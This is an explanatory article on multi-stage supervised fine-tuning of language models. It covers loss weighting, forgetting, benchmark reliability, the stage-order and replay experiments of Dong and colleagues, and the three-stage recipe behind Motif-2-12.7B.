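# Multi-stage supervised fine-tuning: adding reasoning data in stages, and what it does to instruction following and reasoning

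## What staged fine-tuning is and how its effects are measured

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce example answers to prompts. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model, which can only continue text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Many developers now run SFT several times in a row, changing the examples each time. One run may consist mostly of chat and writing tasks, and the next mostly of mathematics with long written solutions. Developers disagree about the best order and proportions, and about how much each run damages the model's earlier abilities.

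### From pretrained model to assistant

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but at little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The output names George W. Bush, then moves off topic to Florida's governor, a gambling law and the 2009 calendar.

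SFT continues training the model on pairs of prompts and answers. A chat template, a fixed set of markers around each message, shows the model where the user's text ends and its answer starts. The model reads the prompt, but the training objective covers only the answer. NVIDIA's *Stage 1*, a documentation page for one of the company's models, describes a setup that gives tokens in the assistant's answer a weight of 1 and tokens from the user or the system a weight of 0. In an exercise that Lambert supplies with the book, a one-billion-parameter base model rambles and repeats the prompt at first, but after only a few hundred steps it answers concisely and stops. For a full-scale assistant, Lambert suggests around a million prompts, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that.

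The objective, or loss, is the average negative log-probability of the answer tokens. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to the correct next token after seeing the prompt and the answer so far. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the average. Pretraining uses the same formula on different data. Nothing in it checks whether an answer is right, so the model imitates good and bad examples alike, and developers often take the answers from a stronger model, the teacher model.

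General data and reasoning data look quite different. The general example in the table is adapted from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) by Zhou, Lu and colleagues. The reasoning example is a short one made up for comparison.

| | General example | Reasoning example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Who built the first artificial ice rink? Give name, location and year, in fewer than 487 words. | How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or of 5, but not of both? |
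| Answer to reproduce | Name: John Gamgee. Location: London, England. Year: 1876. | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. The 6 multiples of 15 sit in both lists and must leave both, so 33 + 20 − 12 = 41. Check on 1 to 15: 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, and the numbers are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12. That fits. The answer is 41. |

The working in the right-hand column is a reasoning trace, though real traces are far longer. In Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, an account of training its small open model SmolLM3, one set of reasoning examples averages 8,859 tokens per example, compared with 444 for a set of instruction-following examples.

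### Stages and schedules

A stage is one continuous SFT run with its own data mix, learning rate and starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). A single run over shuffled data is one stage, even if it mixes many kinds of data. Not all developers use the word this way. Hugging Face calls an early run on reasoning data "mid-training" and treats it as continued pretraining, although the run used a chat template.

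Apart from the data mix, four settings commonly differ between stages, and any of them can change the result.

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Lambert puts the SFT rate at 10 to 100 times lower than the pretraining rate. The OLMo 2 models, for example, peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. On SmolLM3, Hugging Face got the best average scores with rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵, and scores on competition mathematics fell sharply at higher rates.

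Training SmolLM3 for five epochs (passes over the data) instead of one raised its scores by a few points on average, but nearly doubled its score on programming problems in thinking mode, where the model writes a reasoning trace before it answers.

A maximum length of 8,192 tokens fits ordinary chat but cuts off the average example in that long reasoning set before its final answer, so the model would train on unfinished reasoning. Hugging Face used 8,192 tokens for a mix without reasoning traces and 32,768 for mixes with them.

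The starting checkpoint is usually the end of the previous stage, though a developer can also go back to an earlier one.

With 900 general examples and 100 reasoning examples, there are four basic schedules:

1. Everything mixed: one stage over all 1,000 in random order.
2. General first: a stage on the 900, then a stage on the 100.
3. Reasoning first: a stage on the 100, then a stage on the 900.
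4. Either order with replay: the later stage also contains some of the earlier stage's examples, say the 100 reasoning examples plus 90 of the general ones.

Replay is meant to keep the model practicing the earlier skill while it learns the later one. Any proportion of data can be replayed. The second SFT stage in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reuses 85% of the first stage's blend, so it is closer to continuing the first stage with added data than to training on a new subject.

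There is a reasonable argument for each schedule. Mixing means that nearly every update draws on all the skills at once. Putting general data first lets the model learn to answer and stop before it learns to think at length, and means that training ends on reasoning. One result supporting reasoning first comes from Hugging Face, which trained SmolLM3 on five epochs of reasoning data followed by its ordinary baseline mix, and compared it with a model trained only on the baseline mix. In thinking mode, scores on competition mathematics and programming nearly tripled, and scores on graduate-level science rose by ten points. Even in non-thinking mode, scores on the reasoning benchmarks rose by about four to six points. But the better model had also trained on much more reasoning data, so the comparison supports adding such a stage without showing whether the order mattered. Testing that would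 have required training on the same data in the opposite order or in one mixed run.

### Sample share and token share

"Ten per cent reasoning data" can refer to a share of samples or a share of tokens, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a dataset has 900 general samples with 400 answer tokens each and 100 reasoning samples with 8,000 each. The general data has 360,000 answer tokens and the reasoning data has 800,000, so reasoning makes up 10% of the samples but 69% of the answer tokens.

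Which share counts depends on how the training code averages the loss over a batch, the group of samples behind one update. Write $\ell_t$ for the loss on one token, $\mathcal{B}$ for the batch and $n_c$ for the number of answer tokens in sample $c$. *Nemotron 3 Super* gives both versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{t \in c} \ell_t}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{B}} n_c} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{t \in c} \ell_t$$

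Under the per-token average every token has the same weight, and reasoning carries 69% of the loss in the example. It would take only 48 reasoning samples in the 1,000 to reach half. Under the per-sample average every sample has the same weight, reasoning carries 10%, and a token in a short general answer weighs twenty times as much as a token in a long trace. (These weights are only a rough guide to influence, since a token that the model already predicts well hardly moves the weights at all.)

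The per-token average is the usual choice for SFT, which is why Hugging Face advises developers to balance a mix by tokens. In its baseline mix, the long reasoning set supplies 0.9% of the examples but 10.8% of the tokens. Similarly, the 90 general samples replayed in the fourth schedule make up 47% of that stage's samples but about 4% of its tokens, so they may offer little protection under a per-token average. NVIDIA's engineers found that a single stage of SFT left their model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output, so they switched to the per-sample average for the second stage to stop long answers from dominating. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same problem in two reinforcement-learning runs that differ only in the line of code that sets the average. One drifted towards concise answers and the other towards rambling.

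Sometimes the code does neither. To save memory, training programs split a batch into smaller pieces, and several popular ones took the average within each piece and then averaged the pieces. If one piece holds a single 400-token answer and another a single 8,000-token trace, each gets half the weight, whereas a true per-token average would give the trace 95%. The real mix then depends on how the hardware divides the batch. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, traced a performance gap between its own training code and other set-ups largely to this kind of fault, and moved to a summed loss. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. Correcting the average alone raised the mean score over six benchmarks from 48.3 to 49.1, a gain about the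 size of the variation between repeated runs. That model was trained only on mathematics with traces, and the fault could matter more in a mix of short chat and long traces, where lengths are much more uneven.

### Why a model might lose a skill

All of a model's skills share one set of weights, but the loss measures only performance on the current stage's data. If a stage has no examples of writing exactly three paragraphs, an update that improves algebra can lower the loss while damaging that ability. The damage goes unnoticed until someone tests for it. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Large updates make it worse, which is why Hugging Face keeps the SFT learning rate well below the pretraining rate.

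Fine-tuning may sometimes leave an ability intact but add a habit that interferes with it. An early version of Hugging Face's small model, fine-tuned on a science-heavy dataset, replied to "How are you?" with equations. The data had probably made equations the model's default style rather than removed its ability to answer a greeting. A small set of everyday conversations turned out to be crucial for basic chat. Similarly, a model just fine-tuned on reasoning data can write out its reasoning when the user wanted a one-word answer.

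Forgetting is not automatic, however. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on non-thinking data, on thinking data, and on both together, and most scores in each mode were about the same whether or not the other mode's data was included. The exceptions were programming and instruction following, where training on both gave better results than training on either alone. Because this training had a single stage and clearly labelled modes, it provides little evidence about what happens when one kind of data is removed partway through.

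### The yardsticks

Most of the evidence on staged fine-tuning comes from a few public benchmarks. They differ greatly in size, so a single question can change the score much more on some than on others.

| Benchmark | Task | Items | Weight of one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Prompts with instructions that a program can check | 541 | 0.2 points |
| AIME, one year | Competition mathematics, whole-number answers from 0 to 999 | 30 | 3.3 points |
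| MATH-500 | Competition-style mathematics | 500 | 0.2 points |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming-contest problems | 1,055 | 0.1 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, four options | 198 | 0.5 points |

IFEval, introduced by Zhou and colleagues, measures how well a model follows 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas. The prompt-level strict score is the percentage of prompts in which the model obeyed every instruction, and the instruction-level strict score is the percentage of individual instructions it obeyed. If one prompt has three instructions and another has one, a model that misses only one of the three scores 50% at prompt level and 75% at instruction level. In the original tests, GPT-4 scored 76.89 and 83.57 on the two measures, and Google's PaLM 2 Small scored 43.07 and 55.76. Because the gap varies by model, no fixed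 correction converts one score into the other. There are also two loose versions, which allow for things like stray formatting or an introductory line. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of all four scores, which is 81.3 for the same GPT-4 answers. IFEval scores from different reports can be compared only if the reports state which version they used.

IFEval scores also depend on training details unrelated to the order of the data. Hugging Face saw a significant drop when it packed several short examples into one sequence at the same batch size, because packing leaves fewer updates per epoch. If two stages use different settings, a drop in score between them is therefore weak evidence that reasoning data caused it.

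The usual test for mathematics is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has two papers a year, each with 15 problems and three hours to solve them (*TeamTR*, 2026). With only 30 problems, the score of a model that can solve about half of such problems can move by about nine points in either direction depending on which problems appear. Developers average over many attempts per problem (64 in Hugging Face's case), which averages out the variation between attempts but not the effect of which problems were chosen. Limozin and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.4 points on AIME 2024 across three complete training runs of the same recipe, so a difference of one or two points between two recipes means little. Problems from old papers also end up in training data, and *MathArena* (2025) found many models' AIME 2024 results inflated, often by 10% to 20%. Scores on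 MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the older MATH benchmark, vary less, but the problems are easier, and Hugging Face considers the benchmark largely saturated for reasoning models.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses leakage by dating every problem, so that testers can use only problems newer than a model's training data. It collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and measures the share for which a model's program passes every hidden test. Several models, including GPT-4o, did much worse on the newer problems. However, scores from different time windows are not comparable. The first release had 511 problems. The sixth has 1,055 and runs to April 2025, according to *USA* (2026), and many developers use only a recent subset.

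GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the field answer 65% correctly, while skilled outsiders answer 34% correctly after more than half an hour with web access. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions on which two experts agreed and most outsiders failed. Guessing gives 25%, so the mathematics model of Limozin and colleagues, which averaged 24.6% after SFT, did no better than chance.

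Most of these tests are now too easy for the strongest models. Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* lists GPT-5.2 at 99.0%, and the company's current index of nine evaluations, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, includes none of the five. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) replaced their competition tests with questions from new research papers. The older tests can still show gains and losses between two checkpoints of one mid-sized open model, provided the version, time window and number of attempts stay the same. Even then, a model can get some questions newly right and others newly wrong while its average stays the same, and only a question-by-question count shows this.

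## Dong and colleagues, 2023: skills taught one after another or together

In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained models with versions of all four basic schedules on the same collection of mathematics, code and chat data. The models are weak by current standards and the mathematics answers are short, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The design is still useful because some of the runs differ only in the order of their stages.

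### Models, data and tests

The Alibaba team fine-tuned the 7, 13 and 33 billion parameter versions of LLaMA, an open model family Meta released in early 2023. Each skill had its own training set and benchmark.

| Skill | Training data | Examples | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K RFT: worked solutions to grade-school word problems | 110,142 | GSM8K test: 1,319 problems of the same kind |
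| Code | Code Alpaca: programming requests with answers | 20,022 | HumanEval: 164 programming problems |
| General ability | ShareGPT: users' conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots | 86,060 | MT-Bench: multi-turn questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10 |

Every run made three passes over its data at a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so small differences in the code scores mean little.

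The mathematics answers are short solutions, not reasoning traces. They come from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which used fine-tuned LLaMA models to generate 100 solutions to each GSM8K training question. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues discarded solutions with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation and kept one for each distinct list of equations. This left about 7,500 questions with nearly 15 solutions each. Dong and colleagues do not give the average length, but it can be roughly estimated from their figure for training computation, which is six operations multiplied by the number of parameters, the tokens per example and the number of examples. The total for the smallest model is 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which implies fewer than 600 tokens per example, including the question, compared with 8,859 in Hugging Face's long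 reasoning set.

The experiments test how each skill grows with the amount of its own data, whether skills conflict when one training run mixes their data, whether a conflict depends on the amount or the proportion of the other skills' data, and which training strategy keeps all the skills.

### How each skill grows

For the growth curves, Dong and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time, with amounts ranging from 1/256 of the dataset to all of it. The table gives the number of examples and the resulting scores.

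| Share of set | Mathematics examples | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 33B | Code examples | HumanEval, 33B | Conversations | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 430 | 12.7 | 29.2 | 78 | 14.0 | 336 | 4.00 | 2.30 |
| 1/64 | 1,720 | 22.7 | 44.6 | 312 | 18.6 | 1,344 | 5.11 | 5.99 |
| 1/16 | 6,883 | 35.9 | 54.6 | 1,251 | 22.0 | 5,378 | 5.61 | 6.17 |
| 1/4 | 27,535 | 43.4 | 56.1 | 5,005 | 25.6 | 21,515 | 5.85 | 6.66 |
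| All | 110,142 | 49.1 | 57.9 | 20,022 | 26.8 | 86,060 | 5.88 | 6.63 |

Most of the gain in general ability comes from about the first thousand conversations. The 33B model's score rises from 2.30 to 5.99 between 336 and 1,344 conversations, and the next 85,000 add only 0.64. The usual explanation is that pretraining has already supplied the knowledge and the language, so the conversations mainly have to show the model how an assistant behaves. The figure of a thousand is loose, because no sizes were tested between 336 and 1,344, and the 7B model still gained half a point from 1,344 to 5,378.

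Mathematics takes far more data. The 7B model gained between 6 and 13 points each time its data grew fourfold. Yuan and colleagues had found the same pattern on GSM8K, where each doubling of the data added a roughly constant gain, which was smaller for better pretrained models. The 33B model's scores levelled off, rising only 3.3 points over the last sixteenfold increase. Much of that increase consists of extra solutions to questions already in the set, which Yuan and colleagues expected to help less than new questions would. Code scores rose steadily only for the 33B model. The smaller models' scores varied erratically, and the 7B model did slightly worse with 5,005 examples than with 1,251.

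### When mixing helps and when it hurts

Next the team mixed the same fraction of all three sets into a single run and compared the results with training on the matching set alone. Mixing helped with very little data, raising the 33B model's scores at 1/256 from 29.2 to 36.5 on GSM8K and from 2.30 to 4.58 on MT-Bench. With all the data, mixing lowered its scores from 57.9 to 56.7 on GSM8K and from 6.63 to 6.07 on MT-Bench. Its HumanEval score dropped from 26.8 to 18.9, which is 13 fewer problems solved out of 164. For mathematics, mixing went from helping to hurting between 1/64 and 1/16 of the data at every model size, or between 3,400 and 13,500 examples in total.

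A model with 430 mathematics examples is still learning how to answer questions, and any decent example helps with that. Dong and colleagues argue that once a skill has plenty of its own data, the other sets act as noise. The gain from mixing at low data may also come from extra weight updates. The mixed run has about twice as many examples as the mathematics run, so it makes about twice as many updates, and no comparison holds the number of updates fixed.

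The conflict is worst where two datasets cover the same task in different styles. ShareGPT contains many conversations about code and mathematics. Dong and colleagues removed them, which cut the dataset from 86,000 conversations to 63,000, and trained the 7B model on the full mix again with the filtered dataset. HumanEval rose from 14.6 to 17.7. GSM8K rose from 47.5 to 49.1, matching the model trained on mathematics alone.

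To separate the effect of amount from that of proportion, the team held one kind of data fixed and varied the other. With 1,344 conversations, the 7B model scored 5.12 on MT-Bench when trained with 508 specialised examples (their term for mathematics and code together) and 5.09 with 130,164, although the number of specialised examples per conversation rose from 0.4 to 97. With the full specialised data, GSM8K stayed between 47.2 and 48.5 as the number of conversations rose from 336 to 86,060. Cutting the specialised data to 1/256 of its size lowered GSM8K from 47.5 to 16.5. Each score depended mostly on the amount of that skill's own data and hardly on the amount of the other kind.

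This finding may not carry over to mixes with long reasoning traces. The team's computation estimates suggest that examples in all three sets are similar in length, so each set's share of the samples is roughly its share of the tokens.

### Training in sequence, with and without replay

For the comparison of strategies, plain sequential training runs through code, then mathematics, then conversations. Mixed sequential training combines code and mathematics in one stage and follows it with the conversations. The team's own proposal, dual-stage mixed fine-tuning (DMT), adds replay:

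1. Stage one trains on all the specialised data, 110,142 mathematics and 20,022 code examples mixed together.
2. Stage two trains on all 86,060 conversations plus a fraction *k* of the specialised data.

In the headline version *k* is 1/256, which means 430 mathematics and 78 code examples, or 0.6% of the samples in stage two.

| Training | GSM8K, 7B | HumanEval, 7B | MT-Bench, 7B | GSM8K, 33B | HumanEval, 33B | MT-Bench, 33B |
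|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 49.1 | 6.7 | 2.53 | 57.9 | 15.5 | 3.18 |
| Code only | 4.5 | 18.4 | 4.30 | 6.1 | 26.8 | 4.18 |
| General only | 11.1 | 10.4 | 5.88 | 26.1 | 24.3 | 6.63 |
| Everything mixed | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| Sequential | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 | 47.3 | 24.8 | 6.73 |
| Mixed sequential | 32.6 | 15.2 | 6.02 | 44.2 | 24.4 | 6.43 |
| DMT, *k* = 1/256 | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

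Without replay, the 7B model lost about a third of its mathematics score in the chat stage. Replaying 508 examples recovered nine points at 7B, six at 13B and twelve at 33B, with no loss in chat quality. With replay, the 33B model scored within half a point of the mixed run on mathematics and clearly higher on code and chat. At 7B, the mixed run still scored more than five points higher on mathematics.

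The replayed examples can hardly have taught the model mathematics again, since training on 430 examples alone brings the 7B model to only 12.7 on GSM8K. Most of the skill must have survived the chat stage in some form, and a few replayed examples were enough to keep it usable. Replay therefore worked better than the token counts would suggest. The choice of examples mattered little, since three random draws gave GSM8K scores between 41.3 and 42.0.

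More replay brings the conflict back. With *k* at 1/4, the 7B model reached 48.4 on GSM8K, but its HumanEval score fell to 13.4 and its MT-Bench score to 5.69. With *k* at 1, stage two repeated all the specialised data, and the model did worse than the single mixed run on all three tests. Dong and colleagues conclude that developers have to tune *k* to get the balance they want.

The most direct evidence about order is in the appendix, which reports results from training the 7B model on the three datasets in all six possible orders, without replay.

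| Order of stages | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, mathematics, general | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 |
| Mathematics, code, general | 29.7 | 15.9 | 5.65 |
| Code, general, mathematics | 48.2 | 9.8 | 4.70 |
| General, code, mathematics | 48.2 | 7.9 | 4.59 |
| General, mathematics, code | 37.6 | 15.9 | 3.79 |
| Mathematics, general, code | 26.5 | 16.5 | 3.68 |

The data and the number of passes are the same in every row, so these runs isolate the effect of order. The skill trained last kept most of its score. Ending on mathematics left GSM8K within a point of the mathematics-only model and lowered MT-Bench by about one point. Ending on conversations kept most of the MT-Bench score but lowered GSM8K by 17 to 19 points. *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal* (2025) describes a similar loss in a smaller test with GSM8K and Alpaca, a set of general instructions. After five epochs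 on each dataset in turn, with no replay, scores on the first task fell by 16 to 24 points.

Dong and colleagues put conversations last because they considered general ability the most important for a usable assistant. They never tested the reverse of DMT, with conversations first and a little conversation data replayed during the specialised stage. Their results therefore show that replay repairs much of the damage when specialised data come first, but not that this order is better when replay is used. The later recipe for the Youtu-LLM model also puts specialised data first.

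It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to newer models. Even after training on mathematics alone, the 7B model solved only 22 of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, less than a tenth the size of the largest model in the study, scores 64.4% on GSM8K before any further training, which is higher than every figure in the tables here. However, that score was measured with eight worked examples in the prompt.

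### Smaller tests since then

That GSM8K baseline comes from *StatLLaMA* (Zeng and Huang, 2026), which aimed to specialize a three-billion-parameter Llama model in statistics. Two of its pipelines start from the base model, continue its pretraining on statistics text, and then fine-tune it on a mix of GSM8K solutions, worked statistics answers and definitions. One of the two adds a stage of fine-tuning on 115,000 general instruction examples before that reasoning-heavy mix.

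The general stage on its own lowered GSM8K from 29.5 to 26.7. But after the reasoning stage, the model that had gone through the general stage first scored 36.5, and the model that had skipped it scored 33.9. Zeng and Huang take this as confirmation that a model learns more from reasoning data once it can follow instructions. The gap is 34 questions out of 1,319, from one run of each pipeline, and neither pipeline improved scores on a statistics exam. Because only one of the models had the general stage, the comparison doesn't test the order of the stages, and the higher-scoring model trained on 115,000 more examples.

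Their third pipeline starts from the instruction-tuned model and is more informative about late stages. Every version of the specialist SFT lowered the GSM8K score, by 6 to 14 points, while raising the statistics exam score by up to 4. Preference training then recovered some of the loss, but a further full epoch on statistics questions lowered GSM8K by another 2.7 points. Stopping after 150 steps, with fewer trainable weights, lowered it by 0.2.

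*When Inverse Data Outperforms* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies fine-tuning in stages, but its stages are SFT followed by preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The SFT part compares two kinds of reasoning data, both with long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The forward set has 1,000 ordinary problems, and the reverse set has a reversed version of each. For example, if the original problem asks for whole numbers that satisfy an equation, the reversed version gives the numbers and asks for the equation.

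A 7B Qwen model averaged 42.6% over AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA after training on forward data, 46.6% after training on reverse data and 31.5% after training on both sets together. The mixture has twice as many examples as either set, but a smaller mixture of 500 problems in both directions, which matches the 1,000 examples in a single set, also did worse than either set alone, at 40.3%. At 14B the result is less clear, because the full mixture (53.6%) beat the forward set (50.6%) but not the reverse set (57.4%). Deng and colleagues suggest that the two directions give the model conflicting signals. That would fit Dong and colleagues' finding that sets similar in form interfere most, though here the conflict appears with only one or two thousand examples, an amount at which mixing still helped LLaMA. No run trains on one direction and then the other, so this experiment does not isolate the effect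 of order either.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, come closer with models trained to reason in Greek. They compared a single pass over reasoning examples and direct answers with a two-phase version that trains on the reasoning examples first and then on the mix. In the two-phase models, 33–40% of responses lacked the final answer line the prompt asked for, against 12% after the single pass. But the two-phase version also trains on the reasoning data twice, so the order of training is not the only difference. Three runs of a reasoning-only recipe, differing only in random seed, left out the answer line in 3%, 10% and 41% of cases, and their accuracy ranged from 68.7 to 76.4. If LLaMA runs vary nearly as much, random variation would not explain the 17-point swings on GSM8K in Dong and colleagues' order experiment, but it could explain most of the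 differences on HumanEval.

Siboni and Rostami (2026) tested order more cleanly in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*. They trained small Qwen models on two types of question in consecutive blocks, then swapped the blocks. Both orders used the same examples and seed, and they repeated the comparison with three seeds. In one pairing, they trained the models on definitions and critiques of research methods, then tested them on a third type, questions that combine several facts. Training on definitions last beat training on critiques last by 8 to 10 points at all three model sizes, and on the 4B model it beat shuffling the two together by nearly 8 points.

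The size of the effect depended on the learning rate. When Siboni and Rostami held the rate constant, the gap on the 4B model grew from 9.6 to 15.1 points, presumably because the last block was then trained at the full rate. They had predicted that the more helpful type should always come last, but of the four other pairings in the main test, three showed no clear effect and one showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The training questions all came from the same 88 papers on motor control, so none of the pairings combines general data with reasoning data.

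## Motif-2-12.7B: general instructions first, reasoning second

Motif-2-12.7B is a 12.7-billion-parameter model with downloadable weights. Its SFT began with general instructions and moved on to reasoning, the reverse of the order Dong and colleagues chose for their replay recipe. The developer, the South Korean company Motif Technologies, published the recipe in November 2025 in the *Motif 2 12.7B technical report*. In December it added two more SFT stages and a round of RL to make a reasoning version. Motif Technologies trained at a far larger scale than any of the order experiments, but never tested its order against another. Its most informative measurement comes from the December work, where changing the model that supplied the training examples moved a programming score by almost 30 points.

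### The three stages

The order of general instructions first and reasoning second applies only to SFT, because the model had already been trained on reasoning data during pretraining. Over 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, Motif Technologies gradually raised the proportion of mathematics, science and code, and in roughly the last trillion tokens it mixed in a growing share of reasoning data, kept below 10%.

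| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | About 28 million samples from open and proprietary sets | Open sets for conversation, science, mathematics and code, plus synthetic reasoning data | Stage 2 data without some of the synthetic examples |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Lower than stage 1, no figure | No figure |
| Batch | 32 million tokens | No figure | No figure |
| Duration | No figure | Shorter than stage 1 | "Lightweight continuation" of stage 2 |

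The stated aim of stage 1 is strong general instruction following, but Motif Technologies also writes that every stage targeted multi-step reasoning, code and mathematics. It doesn't publish the share of each subject. The 28 million samples are 28 times the number of prompts that Lambert suggests for a full-scale assistant.

The number of weight updates in stage 1 is also missing, but it can be estimated. For one pass over $N$ samples with an average of $L$ tokens each, in batches of $B$ tokens,

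$$\text{updates} \approx \frac{N \times L}{B} = \frac{28 \text{ million} \times L}{32 \text{ million}} = 0.875\,L$$

If the average sample has 1,000 tokens, including the prompt, stage 1 made about 875 updates, each averaged over about 32,000 samples. The number of updates would be about 390 if the samples were as short as those in Hugging Face's instruction-following set (444 tokens), and about 3,060 if they averaged 3,500 tokens.

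Stage 1's 875 updates are few for so much text compared with other recipes. In *Learning to Reason*, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) trained two 12-billion-parameter models on mathematics for 3,000 updates of about 4 million tokens each, or 11.5 billion tokens in all. On the 1,000-token assumption, Motif's stage 1 went through 28 billion tokens in fewer than a third as many updates. Having so few updates could have hurt instruction following, as it did when Hugging Face packed its examples. Motif Technologies also packed its examples, into sequences of up to 16,384 tokens.

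For stage 2, Motif Technologies first combined open instruction sets after rating each for reasoning density, completeness of the answers and consistent structure. It then added synthetic examples of multi-step logic, algorithms, code and quantitative problems, written by its own and outside models. The conversations in the open sets work somewhat like replay, since they keep general data in the mix while training shifts to reasoning. How much they protected against forgetting depends on their share of the tokens, which Motif Technologies does not state. It reports significant gains in reasoning quality with no loss of conversational fluency, but gives no scores for either.

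Stage 3 removes synthetic examples that Motif Technologies judged redundant or of little use, then continues training on the rest. This is meant to keep the data varied and stop the model from overfitting to the patterns of machine-written text. But the model has already trained on the discarded examples, and removing them can't undo that, so pruning at this stage mainly shifts the balance of training toward the examples that remain. Testing whether this helps would require continuing from the same stage 2 checkpoint for the same number of updates on the unpruned data, and the company reports no such run.

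A single-stage experiment provides better evidence on pruning. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained models on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to about 500,000 mathematics problems. They then repeated the training without the fifth of the solutions that had the highest share of steps containing words like "Perhaps" or "Alternatively", which often mark a jump to a different idea. The average score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 57.4 to 59.4. Removing the longest fifth instead lowered it to 54.5. Whether pruning helps therefore depends on the criterion, and Motif's criteria (diversity, coherent reasoning and "linguistic fidelity") are described too loosely for others to apply.

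### The finished model beside Qwen3-14B

Motif Technologies compares its model with Qwen3-14B, Alibaba's model of similar size, in both of that model's modes.

| Benchmark | Motif-2-12.7B-Instruct | Qwen3-14B, thinking | Qwen3-14B, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.6 | 70.4 | 23.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.6 | 64.0 | 54.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5, October 2024 to February 2025 | 50.03 | 63.5 | 29.0 |
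| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 75.78 | 85.4 | 84.8 |

On mathematics and science, Motif-2-12.7B scores close to Qwen3-14B with reasoning on. On IFEval it is nine or ten points, or about 50 prompts, behind Qwen3-14B with reasoning on or off. Stray formatting explains little of the gap. Motif scores 76.52 on a second version of the test, labelled "soft prompt" and presumably one of the loose versions that ignore such formatting, which is only four prompts better.

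Motif Technologies gives no IFEval score for any checkpoint before the last, so we can't tell whether the later reasoning stages reduced the model's instruction following. The model may have scored 85 after stage 1 and lost ten points, or it may never have passed 76. We couldn't attribute even a known drop to the order of the stages, because there is no baseline trained on the same data in a single stage.

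The two models differ in many other ways. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as Motif had, and Qwen3's post-training included RL, unlike Motif's. Motif Technologies also took Qwen's scores from Alibaba's report instead of running the tests itself. In its model card, Motif Technologies (2025) describes a switch that either forces the model to write a reasoning trace or lets it choose, but doesn't mention which setting produced Motif's scores.

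The benchmarks for the pretrained and finished models allow a before-and-after comparison only across all three stages together. On HumanEval, tested the same way both times, the score rose from 65.9 to 93.2, or about 45 more of the 164 programs. On MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, it rose from 81.5 to 91. Motif Technologies treats its results as evidence for the three-stage curriculum, but in the same passage it also credits the model's attention design, pretraining data schedule and optimiser, without separating their contributions. A single-stage baseline would have taken little compute compared with pretraining. On the 1,000-token assumption, stage 1 processed about 0.5% as many tokens as pretraining.

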